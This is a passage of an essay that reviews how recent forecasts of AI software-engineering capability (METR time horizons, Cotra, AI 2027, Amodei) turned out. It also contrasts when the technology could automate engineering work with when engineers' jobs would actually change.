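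The table does not include the time horizon, so neither an objection to METR's benchmark nor a longer horizon has much effect on the credibility of the forecast for 2027.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have tended to be too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. On 5 March, with Claude Opus 4.6 measured at about 12 hours and ten months of the year left, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

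By November the strongest models had reached a horizon of about 40 hours. The January median was too low, as Cotra had said, but at the current pace the horizon will be only about 50 hours at the end of December, so the corrected forecast was too high. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, and unreleased ones may be further along. Even so, a specialist who worked at METR forecast a quantity that METR measures and was first too low, then too high, within a year.

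Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports that models are doing significantly better than the writer expected. The writer changed their mind only about tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is more like hours or days than months.

The *AI 2027* scenario has done fairly well on the group's own scoring, which put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace in August 2026. But Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. The doubling time in the 2025 forecast was close. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the 80% horizon to double every 4.5 months, and it doubled about every five months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

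In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as the gains from reinforcement learning ran out. A year later, the time horizon METR measures was still doubling every 3.6 months.

Dario Amodei's prediction about code was early rather than wrong. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and probably few companies were further along. Anthropic's engineers still directed the work. The deadline for his January 2026 prediction about the whole of an engineer's job is 20 January 2027. As of August, Claude did none of Anthropic's research and development fully autonomously, so progress would have to be extraordinarily fast for the prediction to come true in full.

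Predictions that the work would disappear go back much further and have a worse record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can, which would have included programming. In 2024 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, suggested more modestly that most developers might not be coding in about 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026. Many engineers now type very little code, but the number of software developers in the United States is still growing. These failures are weak evidence about the next prediction, because nothing like today's agents existed when Simon made his.

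### A date for the technology and a date for the jobs

The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI could do if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. Its first two milestones are set inside a leading AI company, with that company's computing power. Forecasting engineers' jobs also requires guesses about how quickly other employers will adopt the technology, what it will cost them to run, how much more software their customers will buy, and whether laws or clients will require a person to be involved.

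Limited computing power could by itself create a gap between the two dates. Under the AI Futures Project's working definition, Top-Expert-Dominating AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power. Companies would have to choose which jobs to automate first. Software would be an obvious candidate, but an AI company might prefer to use the same computing power for research.

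The AI companies' own targets are less drastic than the forecast for 2027. OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision. Such milestones may be a poor guide to how well agents handle a day's work. A month after OpenAI declared the intern goal met, agents there were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

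Official job forecasts leave out the possibility that the AI Futures Project thinks most likely, which is that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 10% more developer jobs in 2035 than in 2025, roughly a continuation of the recent pace. If such AI does arrive before 2028, there is no obvious reason to expect that growth to continue, and the number of developers in 2035 will depend on what work people still want other people to do. If AI instead never gets beyond tasks that a program can check, the Bureau's figure could easily be too low.
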